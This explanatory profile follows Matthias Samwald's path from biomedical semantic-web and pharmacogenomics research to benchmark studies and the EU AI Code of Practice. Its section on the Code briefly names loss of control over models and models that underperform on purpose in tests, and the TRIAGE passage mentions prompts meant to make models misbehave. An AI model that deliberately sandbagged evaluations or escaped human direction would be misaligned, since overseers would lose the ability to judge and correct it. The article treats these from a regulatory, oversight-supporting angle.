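# Matthias Samwald: from biomedical informatics in Vienna to drafting the EU's AI Code of Practice

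## Who is Matthias Samwald, and what did he do before he turned to AI?

Matthias Samwald is an Austrian AI researcher and an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna, where he leads the Trustworthy AI research group. He trained as a neurobiologist and spent roughly his first decade in research on ways to write down biomedical knowledge so that computers could combine facts from many databases, work that had little to do with today's AI systems. More recently, he co-led the work on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In June 2026 he joined the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, as one of two members from Austria, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's scientific panel* (2026).

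The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT do. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers of such models can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

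### Training and early posts

Samwald studied experimental neurobiology at the University of Vienna and the Medical University of Vienna. He wrote his doctoral thesis on using the semantic web in neuroscience and biomedicine. (The semantic web is a set of web standards for publishing data with explicit meaning, so that programs can combine and query it.) These facts come from *Matthias Samwald*, a profile from the Konrad Lorenz Institute for Evolution and Cognition Research (KLI) in Altenberg, Austria, where he was a postdoctoral researcher. He also held a postdoctoral post at the Digital Enterprise Research Institute (DERI) in Galway, Ireland, at the same time.

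According to his KLI profile, he had previously worked at the Yale Center for Medical Informatics, the Yale Department of Neurobiology, Science Commons (a US organisation that promoted the sharing of scientific data) and the Semantic Web Company, an Austrian firm. The profile describes the main aim of his work as the "transdisciplinary synthesis of biology, medicine, informatics, and philosophy". His papers from these years are mostly more practical, covering data conversion, queries and tools for a web browser.

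The profile has no dates, but the affiliations on his publications supply some. The earliest work in his publication list is *Bringing Neuroscience to the Semantic Web* (Samwald and Adlassnig, 2005), a paper with Klaus-Peter Adlassnig at a conference in Vienna in November 2005. In 2007 his affiliation was a section for medical expert systems at the Medical University of Vienna. By June 2008 he listed Yale, DERI and the Semantic Web Company together, and the following month the company described him as a project coordinator. He listed DERI and KLI in 2009, and only DERI in 2010. The posts therefore overlapped a good deal.

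KLI lists him as a member of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Its members are mostly organisations, so Semantic Web Company's *SWC's Matthias Samwald contributes to W3C notes* (2008) is probably more exact in saying that he belonged to the consortium's interest group for health care and life sciences.

After Galway he returned to the Medical University of Vienna, where he now works at the Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The institute opened in 1977 as the Institute for Medical Cybernetics, in what was then the medical faculty of the University of Vienna, and added "artificial intelligence" to its name in 1984, according to MedUni Vienna's *Machine Learning for Medicine & Biology*. The faculty became a separate university in 2004. The institute took its present name in 2022 and is part of the Center for Medical Data Science.

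It has six research groups. Christoph Bock leads the group on machine learning in biomedicine, and Georg Dorffner leads the one on prediction and signal processing. Others work on medical images, systems biology and the dynamics of neural systems. Samwald's is the only group named after a quality of the AI rather than a method or a field of application.

### Linking a gene, a protein and a disease

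Biologists put their data on the web early, and most laboratories did so in their own way. *A journey to Semantic Web query federation in the life sciences* (Cheung, Frost and colleagues, 2009), which Samwald co-wrote, cited a directory of nearly 200 neuroscience databases on the web. These databases used different names for the same things and stored them in different formats. Ordinary hyperlinks don't help much with this, because they don't specify how the linked pages are related.

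The semantic web replaces the bare link with a three-part statement called a "triple". Ruttenberg, Clark and colleagues (2007), in *Advancing translational research with the Semantic Web*, explained the idea with the human gene TP53. The subject of the triple is the gene, the predicate is "has gene product", and the object is the messenger RNA that the cell transcribes from the gene. Each part, including the predicate, has a web address as its name. If two databases use the same address, a program can assume that both refer to the same thing and merge their data.

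Cheung and colleagues gave an example that runs across several databases. Put into plain English, the relevant statements are these:

- In a knowledge base in Galway: gene entry 2550 is the topic of a certain journal article, and the gene encodes the GABA-B receptor, a protein on nerve cells.
- In a separate mapping file: the GABA-B receptor in SenseLab, a group of neuroscience databases at Yale, is the same thing as the GABA-B receptor in DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia.
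- In a database of drug receptors: gene entry 2550 describes the GABA-B receptor, the drug baclofen activates it, and knocking out the gene can lead to seizures.

The number 2550 does the work. A program can start from the journal article, follow the number to the receptor, and arrive at a drug and a symptom that come from a different database. (Seizures are a symptom more than a disease. The same authors also have a triple that ties the gene APOE to the Alzheimer's disease pathway.)

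The receptor database was a relational database rather than a semantic web source, so one of the team's tools translated between the two. It sent the first part of the question to one source, then used the gene numbers that came back to filter its query to the next.

### What Samwald contributed

Samwald tried the underlying standards out on real biomedical data and documented the results, but he did not write them. Other people edited RDF, the format for triples; SPARQL, the language for querying them; and OWL, the language for ontologies. An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, written so that software can reason over it.

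The best record of this is a demonstration that the W3C's interest group prepared for a 2007 conference in Banff, Canada. *A Prototype Knowledge Base for the Life Sciences* (Marshall and Prud'hommeaux, 2008) describes how the group joined 15 data sources into one store of about 350 million triples on an ordinary PC within two months. The test question was which genes involved in signal transduction (the passing of signals inside a cell) are related to pyramidal neurons. Alzheimer's disease particularly damages one type of these neurons, and signalling proteins are plausible drug targets.

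Samwald wrote the queries together with Alan Ruttenberg of Science Commons. The main query went through four sources in turn:

1. It found articles that the medical literature index files under pyramidal neurons.
2. It collected the genes that those articles mention.
3. It looked up the proteins that the genes encode.
4. It kept the proteins with a role in signal transduction.

One hit was DRD1, a gene for a dopamine receptor. After the group added SenseLab to the store, a longer version of the query could also return the name of the receptor protein, D1. SenseLab had no matching entry for another hit, the gene ADRB2, so the field stayed empty.

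The link between gene and neuron came from text mining. Software had found the gene's name in an abstract, and the index had filed the same article under pyramidal neurons. This shows that someone wrote about both, but not that the gene does anything in those cells, so the query produced a list of candidates for a researcher to check. Marshall and Prud'hommeaux noted that users might want to treat text-mined links differently from those in a database of protein interactions. Users could do this because the store kept each source separate.

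Samwald also helped convert SenseLab to semantic web form, working with Ruttenberg, Kei-Hoi Cheung of Yale and Huajun Chen of Zhejiang University. He and Cheung edited a second W3C document about the experience because, according to its abstract, the steps and pitfalls of such conversions had little documentation. *Semantic senselab*, a journal article, followed in 2010, with Samwald as first author and Chen, Ruttenberg, Cheung, Ernest Lim, Luis Marenco, Perry Miller and Gordon Shepherd among his co-authors. Cheung and Ruttenberg were his most frequent collaborators in this period.

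Both W3C documents are "Interest Group Notes", which the W3C does not endorse. The group did not expect the note on the knowledge base to become a formal standard. Samwald helped to test and explain semantic web standards for biomedicine, but it would be an exaggeration to say that he set them.

### Where the approach ran into trouble

The Banff store was a central copy of other people's databases. Such a copy is fast to query, but it becomes outdated whenever an original changes. In 2009 Cheung and colleagues instead tried leaving the data where they were and sending each part of a query to the database that holds the relevant data. This keeps the answers current, though the query may be slow if a lot of data has to be transferred.

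They also ran into a more basic problem with names. DBpedia, SenseLab and a third collection each had their own web address for "dopamine receptor". A single word could also have several meanings, such as "spine", which might mean the spinal cord or a tiny outgrowth on a nerve cell. The team concluded that having several addresses for the same thing was holding back large-scale integration, which shared addresses were meant to make possible. Some of the repair was manual. While matching receptors between two sources, the team noticed that DBpedia's classification of neurotransmitter receptors left no room for subtypes, and they reported the error.

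Two years earlier, Ruttenberg and colleagues had pointed out that preparing data for reuse often doesn't benefit the person who does the work, because researchers get credit for discoveries and papers. They left open how to change those incentives.

Samwald tried to make the job easier. Samwald and Stenzhorn (2010) observed that surprisingly few semantic web applications had caught on among biomedical researchers, and proposed "aTags". To create one, a user highlights a sentence on a web page, clicks a button in the browser, and attaches a few terms from existing ontologies. For instance, the sentence "Huperzine A acts as a non-competitive antagonist of the NMDA receptor" gets tags for the substance, antagonist activity and the receptor.

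The tags don't record how the terms relate. Five tags are enough to make a statement findable if it says that protein A interacts with protein B in a certain tissue at a certain time, whereas a full set of triples would be large and hard to query. But tags lose information when they describe a small network of proteins that interact in several ways. Samwald and Stenzhorn openly accepted this loss, betting that simplicity would often be more useful than precision.

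The bet is reasonable, but the paper does not settle it. Its data included 1.8 million RDF statements from the conclusion sections of medical abstracts and 100,000 about drug side effects. The paper calls its first results encouraging, but supports this with an imagined search by a pharmaceutical researcher rather than a measured comparison with other search tools. It also says that the approach needs more study and more users.

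### From gene tests to prescribing advice

Pharmacogenomics, the study of how a person's genes affect their response to medicines, was on the interest group's agenda as early as 2007 as a topic for the task force on drug safety. In the following decade it became one of Samwald's main subjects.

A gene test shows which variants of certain genes a patient carries, but not what to prescribe. Someone still has to work out which medicines those variants affect, look up the current guideline for each one, and decide whether to change the drug or the dose. The same result may matter again years later, when another doctor prescribes something else. Few doctors can remember all this, and the guidelines change. Software that matches test results to the guidelines and shows the doctor the advice is called clinical decision support.

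Ruttenberg and colleagues described how such software might handle guidelines in general. A guideline is represented as a set of possible steps, each with conditions that support it and conditions that rule it out. The program reads the patient's record and drops every step that meets an exclusion. For each remaining step, it adds up the weights of the supporting conditions, and it may recommend a step whose total passes a threshold. In their example, a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia supports prescribing a class of dementia drugs, while severe vomiting rules it out. A genetic variant could serve as another such condition. OWL, the ontology language, could not express the weights and thresholds, so they had to write those rules in a different notation.

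Samwald nevertheless took up OWL for pharmacogenomics. *Matthias Samwald*, his page on the computer-science publication index CSAuthors, lists at least 84 papers from 2005 to 2024, and a series of titles from 2011 to 2018 shows how this work developed. It began with ways to represent pharmacogenomic knowledge. He presented an ontology called Genomic CDS at a 2013 workshop for testing OWL reasoning software, with an update in 2014. A journal article on pharmacogenomic decision support with OWL ontologies followed in 2015.

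Samwald also worked on getting this information to the place of treatment. *Pharmacogenomics in the pocket of every patient?*, a paper from 2013, presented a prototype that used QR codes, the square barcodes that a phone can read. In 2016 and 2017, he and his co-authors used Austrian insurance claims to study how many patients could benefit from a gene test done before they need the drug, and how much interactions between genes and several drugs matter.

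The largest project was Ubiquitous Pharmacogenomics, or U-PGx. Samwald co-authored a 2018 article on implementing its decision support in seven European countries. His university, MedUni Vienna, describes him as co-initiator of the project and puts its total size at €15 million in *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024).

By then his research was already moving towards neural methods. The index lists titles on deep learning for medical texts from 2014 onwards. Of its six other entries for 2018, five concern neural or partly neural methods, and the sixth is a pilot study of how medical device rules affect developers of medical software.

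## What did his research on AI benchmarks and language models find?

As Samwald took up neural methods, he also began to study how researchers judge whether such methods are improving. They mostly use benchmarks, which are datasets with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions and the percentage that a model gets right. Researchers use them to compare different models on the same task. His publication list on CSAuthors includes a benchmark for predicting links in biomedical data from 2019, a critique of AI metrics from 2020, and a catalogue of AI tasks and benchmarks from 2021.

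A benchmark becomes saturated when its best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. For example, if five models score between 97% and 98% on a test in which 2% of the official answers are wrong, their ranking is mostly luck. Developers can still gain a few tenths of a point by fitting a model to the quirks of the dataset, but this won't help it on other data, and anyone who keeps using the test will misjudge how fast AI is improving.

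### Mapping 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined how common this is. Samwald designed and supervised the study, and his other co-authors were Kathrin Blagec and Jan Brauner. The data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from AI papers. The team converted the data into an OWL ontology and queried it with SPARQL, the same standards Samwald had used for neuroscience.

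The study covered 3,765 benchmarks (1,318 in language and 2,447 in computer vision) for 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the other half had too few to show much of a trend. Use was also very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

To study the shape of progress, the team kept only series of record scores with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 series, or trajectories, from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several metrics. A clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups:

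- 460 resembled continuous growth.
- 378 resembled saturation or stagnation, with an early rise and little improvement afterwards.
- 241 resembled stagnation followed by a burst.

Not all 378 can be counted as saturated. The team rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, so one that flattens at 60% accuracy looks the same as one that flattens at 99%. Ott and colleagues say a curve may also be flat because the technology has stalled or researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

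The team also wanted a single map of when the gains came in each field, which is difficult because scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of each answer, guessing gives 50%, so that is the real floor, and errors in the test may put 100% out of reach. Working out the floor and ceiling by hand for thousands of benchmarks would have cost too much. Ott and colleagues instead measured each new record against the benchmark's own history:

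r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record score, R_(i−1) is the previous one, A is the first and M is the last. The result, r_i, is the "relative improvement".

A hypothetical benchmark with record scores of 50, 60, 62 and 70 has a total gain, M − A, of 20. As shares of that gain, the three steps are 10/20 = 0.5, 2/20 = 0.1 and 8/20 = 0.4.

These values always sum to 1, because the steps together make up the whole distance from A to M. They show how the total gain was divided among the steps, not how large it was. Record scores of 90, 90.2, 90.24 and 90.4 would also give 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, though the total gain is one-fiftieth as large. A later record can also change the earlier values. If a new model scored 90 on the first benchmark, the total gain would become 40 and the value of the first step would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

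On the resulting map, large relative gains in language tasks cluster slightly around 2018 and 2019, while computer vision shows no such simple pattern. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on a given task, at least as measured by benchmarks, is rather unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts.

Samwald and his colleagues recommended that a benchmark cover many tasks and contain several smaller benchmarks, so that a narrowly specialised model can't saturate it quickly. They also recommended a public leaderboard and several metrics instead of one combined score. They advised benchmark creators to start from pressing real-world uses rather than from whatever data are easy to get.

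Some of this advice came from a comparison of 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. The popular datasets covered more types of task (a median of two, compared with one), and seven of them had a dedicated leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. This is weak evidence that a leaderboard makes a dataset popular, because, according to the paper, a leaderboard may just be a sign that the creators put more work into the dataset overall.

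The study's main limit is incomplete data. To check Papers With Code, the team randomly sampled 365 papers citing any of 20 datasets on the site and found that 14 of the papers reported record scores. Scaled up to all papers citing those datasets, that suggests about 291 papers with record scores. The website listed 95, or roughly a third. An estimate based on 14 papers is rough, but many record scores were clearly missing, so some benchmarks that look abandoned may have had results that nobody entered.

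### What a later study found about saturation

Ott and colleagues described saturation but had no numerical test for it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Samwald did not work on, cites theirs and provides a test. Its index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

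Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, contrary to what many benchmark creators assume. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which seems too few to tell whether privacy helps.

The figure of 29 depends a lot on how one calculates chance. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. They think the full number would make very large tests look artificially unsaturated. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8, but with the full 10,000 it would be almost 0. When they tried the full number on their own data, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more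 trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

### What doctors want from AI

The advice to start from real-world uses drew on another study by Samwald's group, *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022). The EU grant for U-PGx, the pharmacogenomics project, helped pay for both studies.

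The team searched medical and computer-science literature up to November 2020, along with the websites of AI competitions, for datasets of medical and biological text. They found 450, of which 205 qualified as benchmarks, meaning that other researchers could access them and they had a clear evaluation method. Two doctors, Blagec and Jakob Kraiger, then judged how relevant each dataset was to clinical work.

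Only 18 of the clinically relevant benchmarks tested a task that clinicians do, such as answering a question about an X-ray. The other 117 tested narrow technical steps, such as extracting information from clinical documents.

The team then compared the benchmarks with what health workers want. Wolfgang Frühwirt, a co-author at Oxford, had previously worked on a study with thousands of expert ratings of which healthcare tasks should be automated. The team listed the 15 tasks most wanted for automation among those that doctors commonly perform and that language software could help with. Eleven had no directly relevant benchmark, including entering patient data, scheduling appointments and developing treatment plans. Writing reports, first on the list, had three benchmarks, but the report-writing benchmarks in the catalogue all dealt with radiology or tissue images. Processing medical images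 had the most benchmarks, nine, but ranked fifteenth.

Blagec and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that directly affect treatment over paperwork, and that privacy rules keep many hospital datasets from the public. Privacy also limits the finding, because a hospital may well have tested scheduling software on its own records, which the study would not count. The study also left out pure image analysis and predates ChatGPT. These limits don't affect its criticism of the existing benchmarks, some of which contained questions that no doctor would ask, like "What is not pictured in this image?"

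### Prompts, simulations and principles

In 2021 Samwald co-wrote the paper *GPT-3 Models are Poor Few-Shot Learners in the Biomedical Domain*. Two years later he was working with GPT-4 and had become more optimistic. The models in these studies are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Chain-of-thought prompts ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets*, Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2023) compared nine such prompts with simply asking the question. They tested six models on 198 multiple-choice questions from six datasets, two of them medical, for a total of 11,880 runs. Konstantin Hebenstreit, a researcher in Vienna, also worked on most of Samwald's later papers on language models.

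GPT-4 scored 0.71 without a special prompt and 0.83 with the best one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. The best prompt, which another team's software had found by automated search, extends the familiar "Let's think step by step" with a phrase about making sure that the answer is right. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.64 to 0.79 and 0.77 to 0.90), so the gain is likely but not certain.

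Across all six models, the same prompt scored 0.53, against 0.49 for the plain question. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer did not help on average, and asking for an imagined dialogue between a professor and a student did slightly worse than the plain question. Hebenstreit and colleagues call the gains from chain-of-thought prompting "robust" across models and datasets, which seems a bit strong for differences this small.

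They also ran into the problems that Samwald had studied in benchmarks. Many of the crowdsourced questions had no clear best answer. The more advanced models tended to point this out and decline to choose, which lowered their scores. Another model had already been trained on two of the datasets.

*GPT-4 as a biomedical simulator* (Schaefer, Reichl and colleagues, 2024), from a project Samwald led with Christoph Bock, used a related idea. Its method, SimulateGPT, gives GPT-4 structured instructions to describe a biological process step by step, such as what happens in a mouse after an intervention, and to derive its prediction from that description. In four scenarios, including mouse experiments and sepsis treatment, experts rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them and preferred the simulations. SimulateGPT also did better in two tests against real data, on predicting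 which genes cancer cells need to survive and how long patients live before their cancer progresses.

In MedUni Vienna's *"ChatGPT" for biomedical simulations* (2024), Samwald said that language models "could enable a new class of biomedical simulators". The university said the method was for basic research, not clinical use. The study compared the simulations with GPT-4's direct answers, so the results show that the steps helped GPT-4, but not that a simulation in words is better than a mathematical model of the same process.

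In a third project, Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald (2023) considered what a good answer from a language model should be like. For *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models*, they gathered 220 principles from thirty documents and condensed them to 37, ranging from correct formal reasoning to honesty and the avoidance of harm. Developers could use the principles as instructions, as criteria for a model to check its own output, or in training. The group asked 66 experts to rate the list, but only seven did, and their ratings of some items ranged from "not important" to "very important". The list therefore largely reflects the group's own judgement. The group also wrote that it was quite uncertain whether models trained on such principles would follow them.

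### The turn to safety

The principles paper has some of the earliest clear signs of Samwald's interest in AI safety and regulation. It refers to the draft AI Act and presents its method as one part of a wider strategy for alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human values. CSAuthors lists several earlier papers of his, from 2021 and 2022, on whether language models work reliably on noisy or altered text. Those papers are more about software reliability than large-scale danger.

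The 2022 mapping study contains an earlier but weaker hint. Brauner, one of its co-authors, belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future. But the study was about measurement, and according to the paper Brauner only gave feedback on the analyses and the manuscript. His co-authorship shows little more than that Samwald knew someone in that field.

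His group's name changed soon afterwards. In the 2023 slides *Institute of Artificial Intelligence*, Reichl called it "Generative AI" and listed its topics as self-improvement in language models and biomedical simulation. By early 2024, MedUni Vienna listed it as "Trustworthy AI".

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, October 2024) tested six models on 87 patient descriptions from training material for mass-casualty incidents. The models had to decide who should be treated first, who could wait and who was beyond saving. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, supported the computing.

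All the models except the smallest, Mistral-7B, consistently did better than guessing, even with prompts meant to make them misbehave. Reminding them of an ethical theory either made no difference or led to worse decisions. The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too much care and the open ones by giving too little, which Kirch and colleagues consider more serious. Because the right answers in TRIAGE are whatever the triage rules prescribe, a model could do well by knowing the rules, with little moral judgement, though Kirch and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of ethics.

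Samwald's interest in biology led him to consider both the benefits and the dangers of more capable AI. In an undated offer of student projects at MedUni Vienna, *Can language model agents automate biomedical research?*, he hoped for progress against major diseases but warned of new pathogens and the spread of biological weapons. The plan was to estimate how well AI can do each part of biomedical research, how fast it is improving, and how much it would speed up the research overall. The estimates would draw on benchmarks and also on data about what researchers actually use, because benchmark results can give a distorted picture.

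According to MedUni Vienna's *Samwald Group*, the group now develops policies to get the most out of general-purpose AI in medicine while minimising "systemic risks". On his website, samwald.info, Samwald describes his mission as exploring how such AI can "radically accelerate scientific research", and also lists reducing large-scale risks among his group's aims.

In a study with Hebenstreit, published in *Scientific Reports* and announced by the university in January 2026, Samwald examined how much AI could realistically speed up biomedical research. From a literature review, the team estimated that current AI could roughly double its speed. Future systems might speed up physical tasks by up to 25 times and cognitive ones by up to 100 times. But cells and patients still need time to respond, and laboratories, access to data and human oversight may also limit progress. The eight senior researchers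 the team consulted were sceptical of the high figures. Samwald told MedUni Vienna that the benefits would also require scientists "to rethink how we collaborate, publish and review our work".

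## What did he do for the EU Code of Practice, and what has he said about AI risk?

The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code of Practice had to provide it. The Act allowed only nine months to write the Code, with a deadline of 2 May 2025.

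The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, organised the work. In summer 2024 it invited independent experts to apply, and on 30 September it named 13 of them to lead four working groups. Samwald became chair of Working Group 2, which covered identifying and assessing systemic risks.

He had two vice-chairs, according to the Commission's announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). Marta Ziosi studied standards for advanced AI at the University of Oxford. Alexander Zacherl had helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's team for testing autonomous systems, and had worked at DeepMind before that. Both had worked more directly on regulating or testing advanced AI than Samwald, who came from biomedical AI and benchmarks.

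His university, MedUni Vienna, described him in November 2024 as co-chair of the group. In fact he was its only chair. (Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright, did have two co-chairs.)

A week before the Commission announced the chairs, three members of the European Parliament from different parties asked how it was choosing them and how they could produce an adequate Code so quickly. The Commission had not yet answered when it announced the names, Kroet reported for Euronews in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*.

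### How the chairs wrote the Code

The unpaid chairs moderated their groups' discussions, condensed hundreds of written comments and wrote the drafts. A first consultation brought in 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on the day of Samwald's appointment. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March, with rounds of comments in between. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

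The Code grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. In the third, the rules on systemic risk became a separate 61-page document. Companies with systemic-risk models had sixteen commitments in that draft, compared with ten in the final Safety and Security Chapter.

This chapter combines the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired Working Group 3, on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, on how companies manage risk internally. Each group also had two vice-chairs. MedUni Vienna (2025) wrote that Samwald "took the lead" on safety and security, but he shared that role with eight other chairs and vice-chairs.

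The nine chairs could adopt rules that most participants rejected, and according to Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, they sometimes did. European standards bodies, by contrast, have to seek consensus. But the chairs still depended on the AI Office for legal advice and on companies to sign the Code, which would have been useless if none had.

AI companies also had better access to the chairs than other participants. They had their own workshops, while everyone else met the chairs live mainly in four large meetings where few people could speak. Peukert defends this by arguing that only the companies had to follow the rules and that they know the technology best. Both points are fair, but the companies also had the most to gain from weaker rules.

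It is hard to know what Samwald himself contributed. All the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. The public record shows which group he led and which chapter he put his name to, but not which passages he wrote or which arguments he won.

### How a company has to assess its model

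The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The part closest to Working Group 2's remit is a procedure that a company must complete at least once before it puts a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the full text. In outline, the company has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
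2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

In the first step, a company has to consider a wide range of possible harms, including those to public health and fundamental rights. It may conclude that many of them don't apply to its model. But every signatory with a model of this kind must assess four risks:

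- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack much worse, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
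- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It then tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as forecasts, expert interviews and records of past incidents. It uses all this to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word like "moderate".

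The code requires testers to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to watch for models that underperform on purpose. They must have enough time, and 20 working days is appropriate in most cases. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company has searched for such testers and found none.

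Besides benchmarks, the chapter lists other methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Companies also have to show that their results are informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. These rules fit Samwald's criticism of benchmarks well, but many other researchers share that criticism, so the fit is not evidence that he wrote them.

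To decide what is acceptable, a company defines levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do. Suppose it sets one level at the point where a model could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. If the model falls just short in tests, the company can't simply release it. It must leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, or users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the company must take measures such as delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model until the risk is acceptable.

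Each company chooses these levels and judges whether its model has reached them. It has to justify its choices to the AI Office, but the chapter sets no common limit. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure, find the same abilities in their models and reach different decisions.

### What Samwald has said himself

Samwald's own public statements about the Code and the AI Act are short, and come from three announcements by his university.

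The first dates from November 2024, four days after the first draft. Samwald told MedUni Vienna that he saw "enormous potential" for general-purpose AI in biomedicine, such as faster research and better diagnoses. He also wanted people to take systemic risks seriously, from large-scale disinformation to "fundamental challenges in the control of autonomous AI systems". Both concerns have counterparts among the four risks in the final chapter, though others had raised them too.

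He also answered the criticism that the EU regulates too much. He said that US states make different rules, whereas the EU could offer companies one clear framework. This might make AI cheaper to develop and safer.

The argument has some force, but the single framework comes from the AI Act, which applies throughout the EU with or without the Code. The Code adds a recognised way to comply, so companies have less to guess. This may save them some legal work, but the tests and reports cost money. Samwald said only that costs "may" fall, and he gave no estimate of which effect is larger.

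In August 2025, a month after the Code came out, he told MedUni Vienna that the rules created a necessary foundation of trust and were also expected to form a basis for international agreements. He said the task now was to "massively accelerate the development of safe frontier AI" (the most advanced models) in Europe, and called this his next challenge. So he does not see safety rules as a way to slow AI down in general.

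The same announcement wrongly described the Code as "binding". The Code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission has said that it will generally place more trust in signatories, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

Samwald made the third statement after his appointment to the scientific panel in June 2026. He told MedUni Vienna that institutions were "racing to keep up" with AI's effects on science, the economy and government. He said independent experts could help make the European rules effective, and not just more bureaucracy. He also called trustworthy AI and capable AI "two sides of the same coin".

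That may be true in the long run, since a hospital won't use a system it can't trust. But the two can also conflict, because under the chapter he helped write, a company may have to hold back a model that is too capable for the available safeguards.

In these statements Samwald did not say how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen or which risk worries him most, so they are not enough to place him in any particular camp in the debate about AI risk.

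### What the nine chairs said together

The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups published a much more detailed statement with the final text. They called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, while acknowledging "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Samwald shares responsibility for this joint statement, but nobody outside the group knows how strongly he held each point.

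Their main concern was who would have to follow it. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk. The Act, however, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Only a handful of models were above the threshold when the Act passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would be within a few years.

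They argued that this would not serve the purpose of the law, which defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

But a model does not become harmless when better ones overtake it. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it can still do so in three years, when it is no longer among the most advanced. The chapter partly addresses this by reducing some duties for models that are no more capable or risky than one already assessed. That seems a better reason for relaxing requirements than a model's rank among its competitors.

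The chairs also made recommendations about the AI Office itself:

- The unit for AI safety should grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. To attract leading technical experts, the Commission should recruit faster and pay more, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done.
- The Office should have a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, with the option of reporting anonymously, because existing legal protection had gaps.
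- The Commission should review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.
- A separate unit should follow technical developments, since staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that this was nobody's job.

Most of this concerns whether anyone can enforce the chapter. A company's report on its own model is of limited use if the regulator has too few people who can judge its quality.

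### Objections to the Code

Meta, the owner of Facebook, refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis. For example, the Act's article on systemic risk does not expressly require tests by outsiders, but the chapter normally does. On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate, meaning that it covered the Act's requirements. That finding does not settle whether the Code also adds to them.

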